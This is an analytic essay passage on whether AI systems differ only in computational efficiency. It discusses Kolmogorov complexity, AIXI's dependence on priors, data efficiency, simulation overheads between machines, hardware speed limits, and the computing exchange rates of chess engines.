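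A commenter on Häggström's post suggested that the core of a superintelligence might be a rather short program. Mathematicians take for granted that anyone can in principle understand every established result, and the commenter saw this as a sign that such a program could exist. Finding it would still require some guidance about where to look, because blind search can't reach even quite short programs.

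Researchers can also get a program by copying an existing one. Häggström compares setting up a brain simulation to copying, where the work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the brain. Another commenter added that this works if instruments can read the strength of each connection between neurons, but if researchers have to find the strengths themselves, they face a hard search again.

Running the copy requires its own computation. Husfeldt roughly estimated that it would take 100 billion ordinary computers, assuming that the work grows with the square of the number of neurons. Someone objected that each neuron has only about 1,000 connections. With Häggström's figure of 10^14 connections, and 100 operations per second for each, ten million of Husfeldt's computers would be enough. All these figures depend on guesses about how simple neurons are, but they show how much less computation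 it could take to run a known program than to find an unknown one.

A universal computer can list all programs and run each in turn, so someone who thinks AI systems differ only in efficiency can answer that a missing program is one the system hasn't found yet. This is true of the computer's repertoire, but the answer treats "the system" as the computer alone. The monkey's computer has the same repertoire as anyone else's, yet the monkey and computer together never produce a banana without outside help. Giving the monkey a copy of the right program would quickly close the gap on the same hardware.

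### Shortest descriptions and the choice of machine

A short program can print the digits 0 and 1 alternately a million times, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. This length depends on the computer, because a program may be short in one machine's language and long in another's.

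The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of computer matters. Write K_U(*x*) for the length of the shortest program that prints string *x* on universal computer U. For any other universal computer V, there is a fixed number *c* such that, for every string *x*:

K_U(*x*) ≤ K_V(*x*) + *c*

The proof relies on U being universal, which means that some program of length *c* makes it simulate V. Adding that program to the front of V's shortest program for *x* makes U print *x*. The fixed overhead of *c* is in program length, not running time.

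The constant *c* can be arbitrarily large. An engineer could toss a coin a billion times and build V so that the one-digit program "0" prints the results. V's other programs all start with 1 and otherwise work as they do on U. U almost certainly has no program for those results much shorter than a billion bits, so *c* must be close to a billion. The theorem is then practically useless for comparing the two machines on strings of a few thousand bits.

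This affects learning through Solomonoff's method of prediction, which gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The method keeps the programs that match the data so far and predicts whichever next digit has more weight. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the method drops the programs that predicted the wrong digit. If the true sequence has a program of *k* bits, that program starts with a weight of 1/2^*k* and is never dropped. After *m* mistakes the total remaining weight is at most 1/2^*m*, so *m* can't exceed *k*.

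*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, concludes that prediction works with any universal machine, in the sense that changing the machine changes the number of mistakes only by a constant. In the coin example, though, a learner based on V makes at most one mistake, while a learner based on U can expect to get about half of the billion digits wrong. Both learners already have unlimited time and memory, so better hardware wouldn't remove this difference, which comes from how well their starting assumptions suit the data.

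In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues more broadly that the behaviour of software depends on the hardware that interprets it, and that this undermines claims about the intelligence of software alone. This seems overstated for ordinary computing, because engineers work hard to make the same program give the same output on different machines. The argument is more convincing for a learner that prefers short programs, because the machine determines which programs are short.

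### An ideal agent that never recovers

A predictor that starts badly will still catch up because the data keep arriving whatever it predicts, but an agent's observations depend on what it does. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Marcus Hutter studied how this affects AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter designed to maximize reward. AIXI's prior, the weights it initially gives to programs, comes from the choice of universal machine.

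Leike and Hutter found priors that make AIXI behave terribly. One of them gives nearly all the weight to worlds where any departure from a certain routine leads to zero reward forever. If the routine yields even a little reward, AIXI expects to lose by trying anything else, so it sticks to the routine and never gets the evidence that would prove it wrong, even if a single different action would bring more reward. Leike concludes in his thesis that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI, because a bad choice of universal Turing machine can have drastic consequences.

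They also considered a measure of intelligence that Hutter had developed with Shane Legg, which scores an agent on its rewards in all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. Which environments count as simple again depends on the universal machine. AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an unfavourable choice of machine, and almost any ordinary program can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a favourable one. AIXI is therefore the most intelligent possible agent only relative to a particular choice of machine.

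AIXI provides a strong counterexample to the view that AI systems differ only in efficiency. Two versions of it can both have infinite computing power and follow the same rule, yet one can do well while the other repeats the same routine forever.

One can reasonably reply that nobody can build AIXI, since no computer can carry out its calculations, and that engineers wouldn't choose such a perverse prior. They could also make an agent try unpromising actions now and then. Leike considers requiring that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. This would rule out the strangest choices, but he says it only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. And an agent that explores more, or starts with a more sensible prior, has a different program. These replies suggest that sensible designs will avoid the worst failures, but they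 also imply that design matters even with unlimited computing power.

Even an agent with a sensible general prior can do worse than a specialized one. Bill Hibbard remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that some agents will do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with a lot of knowledge about it. He wouldn't recommend riding in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Even with infinite computing power, AIXI would drive dangerously until it had learned about roads.

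### Whether needing more data counts as inefficiency

Computing can replace data up to a point. Suppose a game follows one of 1,024 equally likely rules, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. A learner that checks the rules one by one will need about 500 experiments on average. With more computing, it could plan experiments that each eliminate half of the remaining rules, and it would need only ten. Further computing cannot lower the average below ten, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 cases. The learner could do better only with prior knowledge. If it already knew that the rule was one of eight, three experiments would be enough, but it would have had to get that knowledge from somebody else or from earlier experience.

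ARC Prize reports cost, which reflects computing, separately from action counts, which reflect how much experience of a game a player needs. At the maximum setting, with the Provider Adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. People still use far less energy. ARC Prize estimates that a tester's brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session, long enough to attempt around nine games.

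So Astra can be more efficient than people in actions but less efficient in energy. The action counts also leave out what each player learned beforehand. Astra's training included far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the human testers had years of experience with objects, obstacles and other games. A system may need little data for a new task because it has already learned from a lot of other data.

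Whether AI systems "differ only in efficiency" depends on which resources count towards efficiency. Deutsch counts only speed and memory, which makes the claim false for learners, because two systems with the same speed and memory can need very different amounts of data. If efficiency includes data, the claim is easier to defend, since a learner that needs ten times as many examples is one-tenth as efficient in its use of data. But the claim still fails for the version of AIXI that is stuck in its routine, which would never reach the other version's results with any amount of time, memory or further experience of the kind it chooses to have.

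The broader definition also weakens the argument that faster computers will make the differences unimportant. If doctors have recorded only 200 cases of a rare disease, a system that can learn to diagnose it from 100 cases is useful now, and one that needs 2,000 isn't. A faster processor lets the second system go through the 200 records more quickly, but it doesn't provide the 1,800 more that it needs.

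## Whether the cost of simulation shrinks as computers get faster

A faster processor might close a gap between two systems that consists only of computing time, but not one caused by missing data, such as medical records that nobody has collected. Suppose machine A runs a program directly and machine B has to simulate A. Whether B's disadvantage shrinks as computers improve depends on how its overhead grows with the length of the run, and on whether people use the extra speed to finish the same jobs sooner or to take on bigger ones.

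### Speeding up both machines

If A needs *T* steps for a job and B needs 100 × *T*, then at *s* steps a second A takes *T*/*s* seconds and B takes 100 × *T*/*s*. The speed cancels out of the ratio, so B takes 100 times as long as A whenever both run on the same hardware, however fast it is.

The delay in seconds shrinks as computers get faster. At a billion steps a second, a job of a trillion steps takes A about 17 minutes and B about 28 hours. If both machines become a million times faster, A finishes in a thousandth of a second and B in a tenth of a second, and a person waiting for the answer would barely notice the difference. This is probably why the idea of a shrinking gap is attractive, and it is largely right for a job that never gets bigger.

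B still performs 100 times as many operations, though, and those operations cost money. If the job costs a hundredth of a cent on A and a cent on B, a firm that runs it a billion times pays $100,000 on A and $10 million on B.

### The known overheads

The factor of 100 is only an example. Theorists have worked out the overhead for several specific pairs of machines, beginning with Turing machines that have different numbers of tapes.

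A two-tape machine has a separate head on each tape and can move one while the other stays put. It can compute only what a one-tape machine can, but it can be much faster. To check whether a string of a million letters reads the same backwards, a two-tape machine can copy the string onto its second tape, return one head to the start, and compare the two copies in opposite directions, which takes about three million steps. A one-tape machine that carries one letter at a time between the ends of the string needs about 250 billion steps.

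Hartmanis and Stearns proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, the 1965 paper that contains the time hierarchy theorem, that a one-tape machine can do in about *T*² steps what a machine with several tapes does in *T*. The one-tape machine can store the contents of all the tapes side by side on its own tape and mark where each head is. To imitate a step, it walks between the marks, and after *T* steps no two marks can be more than 2*T* squares apart. It therefore makes *T* walks, each no longer than a constant multiple of *T*.

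A cleverer simulation can't always avoid squaring the time. Hennie and Stearns, in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines*, cite Hennie's earlier proof that some tasks take the square of the time on a machine with one tape instead of two. Maass, in *Quadratic lower bounds for deterministic and nondeterministic one-tape Turing machines*, later proved quadratic lower bounds even for machines with an extra tape used only for reading the input.

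A second tape makes a great difference. Hennie and Stearns showed in 1966 that a two-tape machine can simulate a machine with any fixed number of tapes in about *T* × log *T* steps. Their simulator keeps the symbol that each original head is reading in one fixed place, the home column. When an original head moves, the simulator shifts its record of that tape instead. Shifting the whole record every time would again take about *T*² steps, so the simulator moves only the part near the home column:

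1. On each side of the home column, it divides its main tape into areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 columns and so on, each twice as long as the last.
2. Each area has room for two layers of symbols, but starts with only one.
3. When a head moves, the simulator takes the next symbol from the nearest area that has one and puts the displaced symbol on the other side, where the spare layer gives it room.
4. If it has to go as far as a distant area, it uses the second tape to rearrange everything nearer, so that the nearer areas have one full layer again.

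A rearrangement that reaches the tenth area involves about a thousand columns on each side. But it leaves 511 symbols in the nearer areas on each side, so at least 512 moves must pass before the simulator needs another that reaches as far. Averaged over those moves, the work is a small fixed number of steps per move. The same is true for every other size of area, and a run of *T* steps involves about log₂ *T* sizes, or 30 for a billion steps.

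Simulating many processors on a single one also adds overhead. If A has *p* processors working at once, B can simulate one step of each in turn, so a run of *T* rounds takes about *p* × *T* steps, plus some bookkeeping. The slowdown is a constant factor only while *p* stays fixed. If A's owners keep adding chips and can keep them all busy, B falls further behind.

These machines all follow classical physics. Steane wrote in 1997 that computers had become much faster and smaller since Turing, but that the essential idea of a computer had not changed, and that quantum mechanics might change it. *A Dichotomy for Exact Quantum Circuit Amplitudes* (2026) traces the question of overhead to the physicist Richard Feynman, who asked in 1982 whether an ordinary computer with access to random numbers could reproduce the statistics of a quantum system.

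A quantum circuit applies a series of operations, called gates, to qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. The direct way to simulate *n* qubits is to keep a number, called an amplitude, for each of their 2^*n* possible combinations of values, and to update them all at every step. Fifty qubits have about 10^15 amplitudes, and each further qubit doubles the work. Some circuits are far easier to simulate. If every gate acts on only one qubit, for example, a simulator can follow each qubit separately, and fifty qubits need only 100 amplitudes.

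Simulating quantum circuits in general is widely believed to take exponential time, according to *Classical Clifford+T Sampling without Computing Marginals* (2026). *A Graphical #SAT Algorithm for Formulae with Small Clause Density* (2022) gives a bound of about 1.3783^*G* steps for calculating one amplitude exactly, where *G* is the number of gates from a particular set. That is roughly 10^14 steps for 100 such gates and 10^139 for 1,000.

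The best known bound is now slightly below exponential. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (Ben Daniel, 2026) describes a method whose running time for a circuit of *G* gates is 2 to the power of some multiple of *G*/√(log *G*). With logarithms to base two, the divisor √(log *G*) is 4 for 65,536 gates and reaches 8 only at about 18 billion billion gates. The method relies on an Anthropic preprint that referees had not yet approved in November 2026, although some of its proofs have computer-checked versions. The improvement matters for theory, but the overhead is still enormous for large circuits without special structure.

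The table leaves out constant multipliers, except for a one-off cost, which it sets at a trillion steps.

| Simulated machine | Simulator | Steps needed to simulate *T* steps | Ratio at *T* = 10^9 | Ratio at *T* = 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any machine that the simulator can first copy | A machine able to build the copy | *T* + 10^12 | 1,001 | 1.000001 |
| *p* processors | One processor | *p* × *T* | *p* | *p* |
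| Many tapes | Two tapes | *T* × log₂ *T* | 30 | 60 |
| Two tapes | One tape | *T*² | 10^9 | 10^18 |
| 50 qubits, simulated directly | Ordinary computer | 2^50 × *T* | 10^15 | 10^15 |

The ratio in the quantum row depends on the number of qubits and not on the length of the run. Each time an ordinary computer doubles in both speed and memory, it can directly simulate one more qubit in the same time. If engineers add more than one reliable qubit per doubling, the gap widens.

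These ratios are all for time, but a simulator can use much less memory than the machine it simulates. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) that a simulator can reproduce *T* steps of a many-tape machine using about √(*T* × log *T*) squares of memory. For a trillion steps, that is around six million squares, ignoring constant factors, while the original machine may have written on a trillion. The best earlier result, from 1975, was *T*/log *T*, or about 25 billion squares.

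The simulator saves memory by recalculating parts of the run instead of storing them. Quantum simulation allows a similar trade-off. Ben Daniel notes that a simulator that goes through pairs of computation paths one at a time needs memory proportional only to the length of the run, but the number of pairs grows exponentially. A simulator can therefore need little extra memory and still take impractically long to run.

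### Longer runs before the same deadline

People often use faster computers to do more work by the same deadline. A weather forecast for tomorrow has to be ready today, so a faster machine lets forecasters run a more detailed model. In that case *T* grows along with speed. If the deadline is one second, *T* is 10^9 on a machine that performs a billion steps a second and 10^18 on a machine a billion times faster.

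For a one-off cost of *c* steps, the ratio is 1 + *c*/*T*, which approaches 1 as *T* grows. This is the only case in the table where faster hardware makes the overhead negligible, and Dewey doesn't expect it to apply in general to computers in the near future. The overhead becomes negligible only if the one-off work speeds up along with everything else. If B needs a year in a factory to build its copy of A and the deadline is ten years away, the delay takes up a tenth of the available time at any chip speed.

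With *T* × log *T*, the ratio only doubles, from 30 to 60, while speed rises a billionfold. For practical purposes this is close to a constant factor, though it still grows. With *T*², the ratio is *T*, so every doubling of speed doubles B's relative disadvantage.

We can also express the gap as a hardware lag, the number of times A's speed could halve before A got no more done than B by the deadline.

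| Overhead | B's lag at 10^9 steps | B's lag at 10^18 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost of 10^12 steps | B can't finish preparing | Almost none |
| Constant factor of 100 | 6.6 doublings | 6.6 doublings |
| *T* × log₂ *T* | 4.7 doublings | 5.8 doublings |
| *T*² | 15 doublings | 30 doublings |

If speed doubled every two years, the constant factor would keep B about 13 years behind A. With the quadratic overhead, the lag would grow from 30 years to 60, at which point B, running at a billion billion steps a second, would achieve no more by the deadline than A did at a billion.

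When B's extra work is a one-off preparation, the gap closes abruptly. With 10^9 steps before the deadline, B gets through only a thousandth of its preparation and produces nothing. With 10^12 it finishes preparing just as the deadline arrives, and with 10^13 it completes 90 per cent as much as A.

### What a factor of 100 does to capability

We can't tell from the ratio between two machines' running times which tasks either can finish. In the next table, both machines have the same budget, and B always needs 100 times as many steps as A. A budget of 10^12 steps therefore gets B as far as 10^10 steps would get A, and a budget of 10^24 gets B as far as 10^22 would get A. The first three rows show the rounded size of the largest problem each machine can solve.

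| Task | A with 10^12 steps | B with 10^12 steps | A with 10^24 steps | B with 10^24 steps | How the gap changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs 2^*n* steps | 40 | 33 | 80 | 73 | B's *n* is always 6.6 lower |
| Needs 2^√*n* steps | 1,590 | 1,100 | 6,360 | 5,340 | Grows in size, shrinks in proportion |
| Needs *n*³ steps | 10,000 | 2,150 | 100 million | 21.5 million | B's *n* is always 4.6 times smaller |
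| Always needs 10^12 steps | Finishes | 1% done | Finishes | Finishes | Closes after 6.6 doublings of speed |
| Race to finish first | Wins | Loses | Wins | Loses | Never closes |

The 6.6 is used because 2 to the power 6.6 is about 100, and the 4.6 because 4.6 cubed is about 100.

A lock with *n* switches that can be opened only by trying every combination is an example of the first row. The largest lock B can open always has about seven fewer switches than the largest A can open. B reaches 83 per cent of A's *n* with the smaller budget and 92 per cent with the larger one, so it is catching up proportionally. But it is always possible to choose a lock that A can open and B can't. Whether the gap counts as shrinking depends on whether people care about the proportion or about the particular locks that B can't open.

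Natural tasks known to need 2^*n* steps are harder to find. The usual candidate is 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether some choice of values for *n* yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. The exponential time hypothesis is the conjecture that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(ε*n*) steps, for some fixed ε above zero.

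In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its models had disproved this hypothesis. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed it, were helping to organise an independent review with Williams, who had long doubted it. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) already treat it as false and give the exponent in the new running time as a multiple of *n* × log log *n*/√(log *n*).

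This exponent grows only slightly more slowly than *n*. If the unknown multiple is 1 and the logarithms are to base two, the exponent is 5 per cent larger than *n* for a thousand variables and 3 per cent smaller for a million. The new methods therefore leave the gap nearly constant at sizes anyone could try.

Brunner and colleagues argue that most of the older results still hold under a weaker hypothesis from 1990, with slightly smaller exponents. One of these results is that no method can exactly solve the travelling salesman problem with *n* cities on a flat map in much less than 2^√*n* steps, which is the reason for the second row of the table. If a method takes 2^√*n* steps, the gap between A and B grows from about 490 cities to about 1,000 as computers get faster, while the number of cities B can handle rises from 69 to 84 per cent of A's.

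For tasks that need *n*³ steps, the proportion stays the same, so the difference in size grows with the budget, from nearly 8,000 to more than 78 million in the table.

Pushdown reachability, a problem in software analysis, is a real example with roughly this growth. It asks whether a program whose procedures can call themselves can get from one point to another. The standard methods take about *n*³ steps, where *n* is the number of control states, and researchers have found only slight improvements. *Pushdown Reachability Requires N^2 Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (Majumdar, 2026) uses the time hierarchy theorem to prove that no multitape Turing machine can solve the problem in appreciably less than *n*² steps.

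If somebody found an *n*² method, both machines could analyse much larger programs, but the gap between them would widen. With 10^12 steps, A's limit would rise from 10,000 to a million, while B's would rise from 2,150 to 100,000. B's limit would then be a tenth of A's, instead of a little over a fifth. Better methods can therefore make a constant factor in speed more important, because they make extra computing more useful. On many-tape machines, Majumdar's proof rules out a gap much wider than tenfold in this task.

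The argument from faster computers works best in the fourth row. A program that transcribes speech needs only to keep up with the speaker. When A first keeps up, B is 100 times too slow. After 6.6 doublings in computer speed, B keeps up too, and users have no reason to prefer A except its lower running costs. At one doubling every two years, this would take about 13 years.

Speeding up two machines equally doesn't change which one finishes first. If A and B look for the same flaw in a piece of software, and A takes one second while B takes 100, A wins. If both become a thousand times faster, A finishes in a thousandth of a second and B in a tenth, so A still wins. But if winning also requires a person's approval, and the time this takes varies randomly by several minutes from one case to the next, the order in which the machines finish hardly matters. The slower step can then decide the race,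 even though B still takes 100 times as long as A to compute.

The difference in efficiency between real AI systems may not be a constant factor. If two model designs have different scaling exponents, which determine how fast error falls as training compute grows, the factor changes with scale.

### Clock speed and thinking speed

The tables give speed as a single number, steps per second, but AI hardware has at least two relevant speeds. One is how many operations it performs per second in total, and the other is how quickly it can finish a series of operations that depend on one another. Adding hardware mostly increases the first.

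People often overlook this when they compare chips with brains. Synapses in the brain typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, while the clock in a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, ticks about a billion times a second. It is tempting to infer that an AI thinks many millions of times faster than a person. The online essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why this doesn't follow, using figures for Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020:

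1. Reading from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks of the clock, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350.
2. Because of such delays, even a tiny matrix multiplication, the basic operation in a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks.
3. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.
4. A language model with 100 layers needs at least 200 multiplications in a row for each token, because each layer has to wait for the one before. That takes about 20 milliseconds, or 28 million ticks.

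On these figures, the model produces about 50 tokens a second. Newer chips change the figures, but the layers still have to run one after another.

The hardware can work on many requests at once in the same 20 milliseconds. With a thousand times as many chips, a company can serve about a thousand times as many people, or run a thousand times as many copies of a model on parts of one project. Each copy still takes 20 milliseconds per token, so a 10,000-token chain of reasoning takes 200 seconds however many chips the company owns.

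Engineers can make one copy faster by splitting each multiplication between several chips, but each multiplication still takes at least 4.5 microseconds. If all 200 multiplications took only that long, a token would take 0.9 milliseconds, about 22 times less than before. This ignores the time the chips need to exchange results. Each chip would also be idle most of the time.

Companies can also use extra hardware to run larger models. If the new model has wider layers, the extra chips handle the extra width, and each token takes at least as long as before. If it has more layers, it does more multiplications in a row, so each token takes longer. Someone who wants faster answers can use a smaller model, usually at some loss of quality.

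Clock speeds have hardly contributed to recent progress. Lu's figure for a typical processor in 2005 was 3 GHz, while the A100 runs at 1.41 GHz and its successor, the H100, at about 1.76 GHz. The newer chips do far more computing because they do many calculations at once. A commenter on the essay, an engineer who works on hardware for running AI models, calculated that an H100 can do about 564,000 multiplications per clock cycle.

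The same engineer argued that machines could still think very fast on dedicated hardware. A model with 175 billion connections could have a separate multiplying circuit for each one, which would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. The engineer estimated that this machine might run one or two million times faster than a brain.

Another commenter objected that signals can't travel faster than light. A single chip with 10^15 of these circuits would cover around two square kilometres, so a signal could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer answered that designers would divide the circuits among thousands of chips, each with its own clock, and link them with light, but conceded that slower systems with shared hardware would produce more economic value for the same silicon and power. The obstacle therefore looks partly economic, though no one in the exchange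 could point to a working machine of this kind.

The essay's claim that there is no meaningful sense in which current models think faster than people is too strong. A commenter later compared a person, who types perhaps one word a second, with a model that writes about 20. This is a real advantage, but it is tiny compared with a computer's lead in multiplying large numbers, which the same commenter put at a factor of ten billion or more.

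Whether B can catch up with A by using more chips, rather than faster ones, depends on the task. If the task splits into independent parts, as trying the combinations of a lock does, B's owner can make up for a factor of 100 by buying 100 times as many chips as A's owner. This doesn't work when each step depends on the one before. If B needs 100 steps in a row for each of A's, it will still take 100 times as long to finish, however many copies of B are running.

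## How much extra computing makes up for a weaker program in chess and Hex

Board games are one of the few areas where people have measured how much extra computing a weaker program needs to match a stronger one. Chess programs, usually called engines, share a rating scale, and testers can control how long an engine spends on each move. How many times more computing an old engine needs to match a new one depends on how much time both get. In the chess tests, this multiple mostly rises as both get more time, even when the difference in ratings shrinks.

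### The Elo scale

In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. If one player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A lead of 100 rating points predicts a score of 64 per cent, a lead of 200 points 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 points 91 per cent. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives human ratings from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882.

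Jones (2021) notes in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that the rating system assumes transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This assumption fails in a game like rock-paper-scissors, so the ratings there are meaningless. Only differences between ratings matter, so numbers from separate rating lists aren't directly comparable.

### A modern engine on old computers

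Stockfish is a free engine that has been at or near the top of computer chess for over a decade. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a user of the forum LessWrong called hippke imitated slower and slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8 could search. Its rating was about 3400 at full speed and fell to 2850 at 68 million instructions a second. A 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994, could run 70 million. A rating of 2850 was roughly Garry Kasparov's level in 1997, when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue, which had 30 processors and 480 special chess chips.

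Using games against older engines, hippke estimated that better software was equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times more computing. The advantage was smaller on the slowest machines, such as 386s, where no method can do very much. The experiment kept memory constant, although old computers had less of it.

A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke revised the estimate using speeds reported online for Stockfish 8 on old processors. This moved the year when an ordinary PC could have run Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. The engines available at the time didn't reach that level on PCs until about 2006.

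### Old engines on modern computers

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke tried the reverse experiment with Rebel 6, a strong engine from the 1990s. It lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, so the match showed only that the gap was very large. In a closer pairing, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, in games of 30 seconds or less. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster in those years, enough to close half of the 379-point gap between the two versions.

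*Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish project's wiki, reports matches between more recent versions, in which Stockfish 14 gets extra time against Stockfish 17. When Stockfish 17 has 10 seconds for the game plus 0.1 seconds per move, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long to play equally well. When Stockfish 17 has 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, the factor rises to about 16. That figure is an extrapolation and may be slightly low, because the published matches stop at a factor of eight, with Stockfish 17 still 46 points ahead. In announcing version 17, the Stockfish project used the smaller figure, promising users of version 14 the same quality of analysis at least six times faster.

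The largest factor comes from an informal test. According to posts in *The future of computer chess*, a 2025 thread on the TalkChess forum, Fruit 2.1 lost heavily to a 2020 version of Stockfish even with 1,000 times as much thinking time. Both engines ran on a single core of a 2020 computer. Fruit was a strong engine when it came out in 2005.

| Older engine | Newer engine | Newer engine's budget | Extra computing the older one needs |
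|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 (2021) | Stockfish 17 (2024) | 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | About 6 times |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) | Stockfish 17 (2024) | 60 seconds, plus 0.6 per move | About 16 times |
| Stockfish 3 (2013) | Stockfish 13 (2021) | Up to 30 seconds a game | About 32 times |
| Fruit 2.1 (2005) | Stockfish (2020) | Not stated | More than 1,000 times |

### Why the rating gap can shrink while the exchange rate rises

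In the same matches, with one common set of openings, Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 at equal time fell from 108 rating points to 72 when both got six times as long. Although the rating gap shrank, the computing Stockfish 14 needed to match Stockfish 17 rose from 6 times as much to 16 times as much.

Draws explain most of the difference. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, and the share of these pairs that ended level rose from 45 to 62 per cent. Two very strong players who start from a balanced position will often draw even if one is clearly better. With openings chosen to be less balanced, Stockfish 17's lead hardly changed, at 165 points with the short budget and 164 with the long one. Adam Hair makes the same point about doublings of computing in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*. When he leaves out draws, the gain per doubling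 falls much less as play improves.

The way engines search helps explain the rising exchange rate. Each extra move an engine looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it has to examine. Newer versions discard more unpromising moves, so the multiplier is smaller. To reach a depth of 10, Stockfish 10 examines about 7.5 times as many positions as Stockfish 17. At depth 30 it examines about 21 times as many, and at depth 49 about 338 times as many. These ratios exaggerate the difference in strength, because a search that discards more moves is also less thorough at each depth.

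### Software for bigger computers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted to know how much of the progress in chess engines came from better ideas and how much from fitting the software to bigger computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he offered up to $10,000 for an experiment with two matches. The first would measure how small a fraction of an old computer's power a new engine needs to beat an old engine. The second would measure how much more power than a new computer provides the old engine needs to compete with the new one.

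Suppose the new engine can win with 1 per cent of the old computer's computing power, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's power to win. Better software then accounts for a factor of 100 even on the task the old engine was built for, and the remaining factor of 100 comes from adaptation to bigger machines.

The experiments by hippke cover both directions, but with different engines, so they don't cleanly separate the two factors. *Experiments*, on the website of the Rebel engine, gives other evidence of adaptation. It describes matches between Stockfish 8 and an older-style engine called ProDeo, with both searching the same number of moves ahead. ProDeo scored 90 per cent at depth 3 but 30 per cent at depth 12. Stockfish discards many moves, which seems to hurt it in a shallow search and help it in a deep one. However, it examines far fewer positions than ProDeo to reach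 a given depth, so equal depth doesn't mean equal computing.

The exchange rate also went up with the budget for Stockfish 14 and 17, which came out about three years apart for much the same computers. So the rise is not limited to engines from different eras of hardware.

In the 2025 thread, the programmer Christopher Whittington argued that most of the progress in Stockfish depends on speed and large memories, so it is partly a mistake to credit it to software. Another post described ice4, an engine whose program fits in 4,096 bytes and is rated 3151 on one computer list. This suggests that good modern engines don't have to be large, although ice4 earned that rating on modern hardware. John Kominek said later in *The future of computer chess* that nobody could fully separate the causes. Stockfish's developers use what amounts to a supercomputer to build software for laptops and phones,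 so even a version that runs well on a small machine depends partly on big ones.

### From points per doubling to a factor

Chess programmers often say that doubling an engine's computing gains it about 70 points. In the Stockfish project's fast tournaments, Stockfish 12 finished between 294 and 361 points above Stockfish 8, depending on the openings. By that rule, Stockfish 8 would need about 4.3 doublings, or about 20 times as much computing, to close a gap of 300 points.

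The measurements by hippke show how far this can be from the truth. They give Stockfish 8's rating at different numbers of positions per move, and each row below allows eight times as many as the row above:

| Positions per move | Rating | Gain from eight times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1903 | |
| 34,100 | 2716 | 813 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 314 |
| 2.2 million | 3240 | 210 |
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 62 |

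Starting from 34,100 positions per move, Stockfish 8 gains 300 points with slightly less than eight times the computing. Starting from 273,000, it gains 272 points with 64 times as much. Starting from 2.2 million, the first three doublings add 28, 20 and 14 points, or 62 in total. If every later doubling also added 14, Stockfish 8 would need 17 more to make up 300 points. That is 20 doublings in all, or about a million times as much computing. But each of the three gains was about 0.7 times the one before. If that continued, all further doublings together would add about 33 points, and Stockfish 8 would never make up the 300.

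The 14-point figure comes from only 100 games, where chance alone can easily move the result by 20 points, but the decline is well supported. In *Experiments*, Stockfish 9 gained 109 points from double the time in very fast games and 45 in slow ones. fastgm's *Elo gain by core doubling* reports that, in tests of 3,000 games each, Stockfish 11 gained 91 points from a second processor thread but only 14 when the threads increased from 64 to 128. Some of that drop may occur because it is difficult to share one search among many threads.

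The example also assumes that the newer engine stays 300 points ahead at every budget, which is unlikely once draws become common. Kai Laskos, who had often discussed limits to engine ratings on TalkChess, withdrew his general claims in 2020. He wrote in *Doubling of time control* that the gain from doubling the time depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws. Running the match with unequal time, as Stockfish's developers did, avoids most of these problems because the testers only need to find the point where the two sides are even.

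### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates who is winning in a position and which moves are worth examining, and a tree search uses those estimates to choose what to examine next. In December 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched about 70 million.

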